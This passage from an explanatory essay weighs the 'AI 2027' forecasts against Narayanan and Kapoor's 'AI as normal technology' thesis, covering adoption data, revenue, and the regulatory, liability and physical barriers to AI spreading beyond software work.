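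The group's record lies between the two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. By August their estimate was 70–90%, which is slower than the scenario but can still be very fast.

Even an accurate forecast of a superhuman AI researcher would be little help in predicting adoption elsewhere, because an AI company faces few of the usual barriers. It builds and installs the system it uses, its work is already on computers, it can test the results on its own machines, and it needs no licence to let AI write code. The AI researcher would affect a hospital or haulage firm only through its inventions, which the hospital or firm would still have to adopt.

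### How fast generative AI has spread

By August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers reached only 20% within three years of their first mass-market model, and the internet reached 20% after two years, according to the St. Louis Fed. These figures seem to favour the fast view.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with the PC equates trying a free chatbot with buying an expensive computer. Most people used generative AI rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They think it may even have spread much more slowly than the PC by some measures. This is a conjecture, because they give no figures for the hours people spent on early PCs.

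Use has grown since then, from about 4.1% of work hours in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept growing by 39% every nine months, AI would assist with half of all work hours by about mid-2030, much sooner than the history of electricity suggests. But the 2024 figure is very uncertain, growth usually slows as a technology spreads, and an hour of work with a chatbot's help may not differ much from one without it.

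*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses the difference between having access to a tool and using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to a thinking model automatically when that seemed useful. This supports the opposing view, that the delay can be shortened, because users' habits had been the obstacle and a change to the product overcame them within days or weeks rather than decades.

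The obstacles to riskier uses are harder to overcome. Most American doctors say they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, according to the same guide. These figures are old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

Revenue is in some ways better evidence than a count of users, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, sooner than most forecasters had expected. But revenue doesn't measure how widely AI has spread. Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by the time Kokotajlo and colleagues published their update in April. The software company that set out to double its pull requests was spending about $10,300 a year per developer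 on Claude Code by April 2026. Fewer than ten million customers spending at that rate would account for the whole $100 billion. Revenue could therefore grow rapidly even if AI were used heavily in programming and only lightly almost everywhere else.

The August update also uses revenue, alongside uplift and METR's time horizons, to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. All three methods gave similar dates. But revenue can rise either because AI has improved or because customers have started using capabilities it already had. A forecaster who attributes all the growth to better AI will forecast too early a date for the automated coder.

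The figures should become easier to check. Anthropic was due to go public in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts.

### Barriers that better AI does not remove

Some obstacles are rules about who may do the work. Medicare, for example, requires a licensed physician to do the final reading, and even a perfect program would not meet that requirement. Better software gives a government stronger grounds for changing such a rule, but someone has to collect the evidence, and people who benefit from the rule may resist. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious.

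Delays caused by liability are easier to shorten with more capable AI. If a system makes fewer mistakes, insuring it should cost less, and a developer can promise to cover the losses, as the maker of IDx-DR does. But insurers need a record of real use before they can price the risk of a rare disaster. A company can't produce that record faster by improving its model, and each major change to the model may make the old record less relevant.

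Physical equipment takes time to build even when the software is ready, as Aurora has found with its trucks. AI might help design better factories, and robots might eventually build them, but existing factories would have to make the first of those robots. Citing the sociologist Karen Levy, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect truck drivers' other duties, such as repairs and dealing with customers, to be much harder to automate than motorway driving.

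Customers' preferences are harder to predict. Some people will always want a human teacher or priest. In other cases, customers may prefer a human mostly because they expect better quality, and that preference could disappear once the machine is better. A passenger who refuses a driverless taxi today may accept one after a few friends have used it.

Competition can also cancel out the benefit after adoption. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer filings, lawyers get through more work but the court doesn't decide the case any sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor see this pattern in legal services and scientific research.

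Much office work faces few of these barriers. A firm can let AI keep its accounts or answer its letters without a permit or a new machine, and mistakes can usually be reversed. If more capable AI shortens the delay, it should do so first in office work. But someone may still have to check the work, as software companies have found with code review, unless the system becomes reliable enough for the firm to stop checking.

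In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise writers on AGI for imagining that it will simply dissolve human institutions. The criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats courts, regulators and professional bodies as obstacles that intelligence removes. But institutions don't always delay a technology. Texas, for example, permitted driverless trucks years before anyone could supply them.

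### What the two sides agree on and still dispute

Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* writer, published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that until strong AGI exists, AI will spread much like other technologies, as industries hand over tasks one by one. They also agreed that strong AGI would be nothing like a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. So they disagree less about near-term adoption than about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

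Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to require long experience of real work, which a company can't reproduce inside a laboratory, so slow adoption would hold back capability as well. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a basic contrast with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasters can't simply predict capability and then add a delay for adoption.

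The *AI 2027* writers and Narayanan and Kapoor all thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* writers expected developers to fix such failures within ten years, perhaps five. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

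One point of agreement lasted only a year. In 2025 all five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* writers agreed "only barely". Lifland and Kokotajlo now see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to strong AGI, will arrive before 2028.

Self-improvement remains the hardest issue to settle. Scott Alexander, also an *AI 2027* writer, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that they had barely discussed self-improving AI, which he considers central. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI lie outside it, so better technical design cannot overcome them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may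 be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and that prediction is already close to being tested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2026 specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander has a side in the dispute, and equalling the best people does not mean clearly surpassing them. But a larger lead would count against the claim that people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

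Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Neither side has defined how reliable that assistant would have to be.

The fast view can be tested sooner. The forecast of November 2026 will have failed if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and nobody has deliberately slowed development. A prediction that AI will take decades to change the economy cannot be confirmed that soon, although rapid change could refute it at any time.
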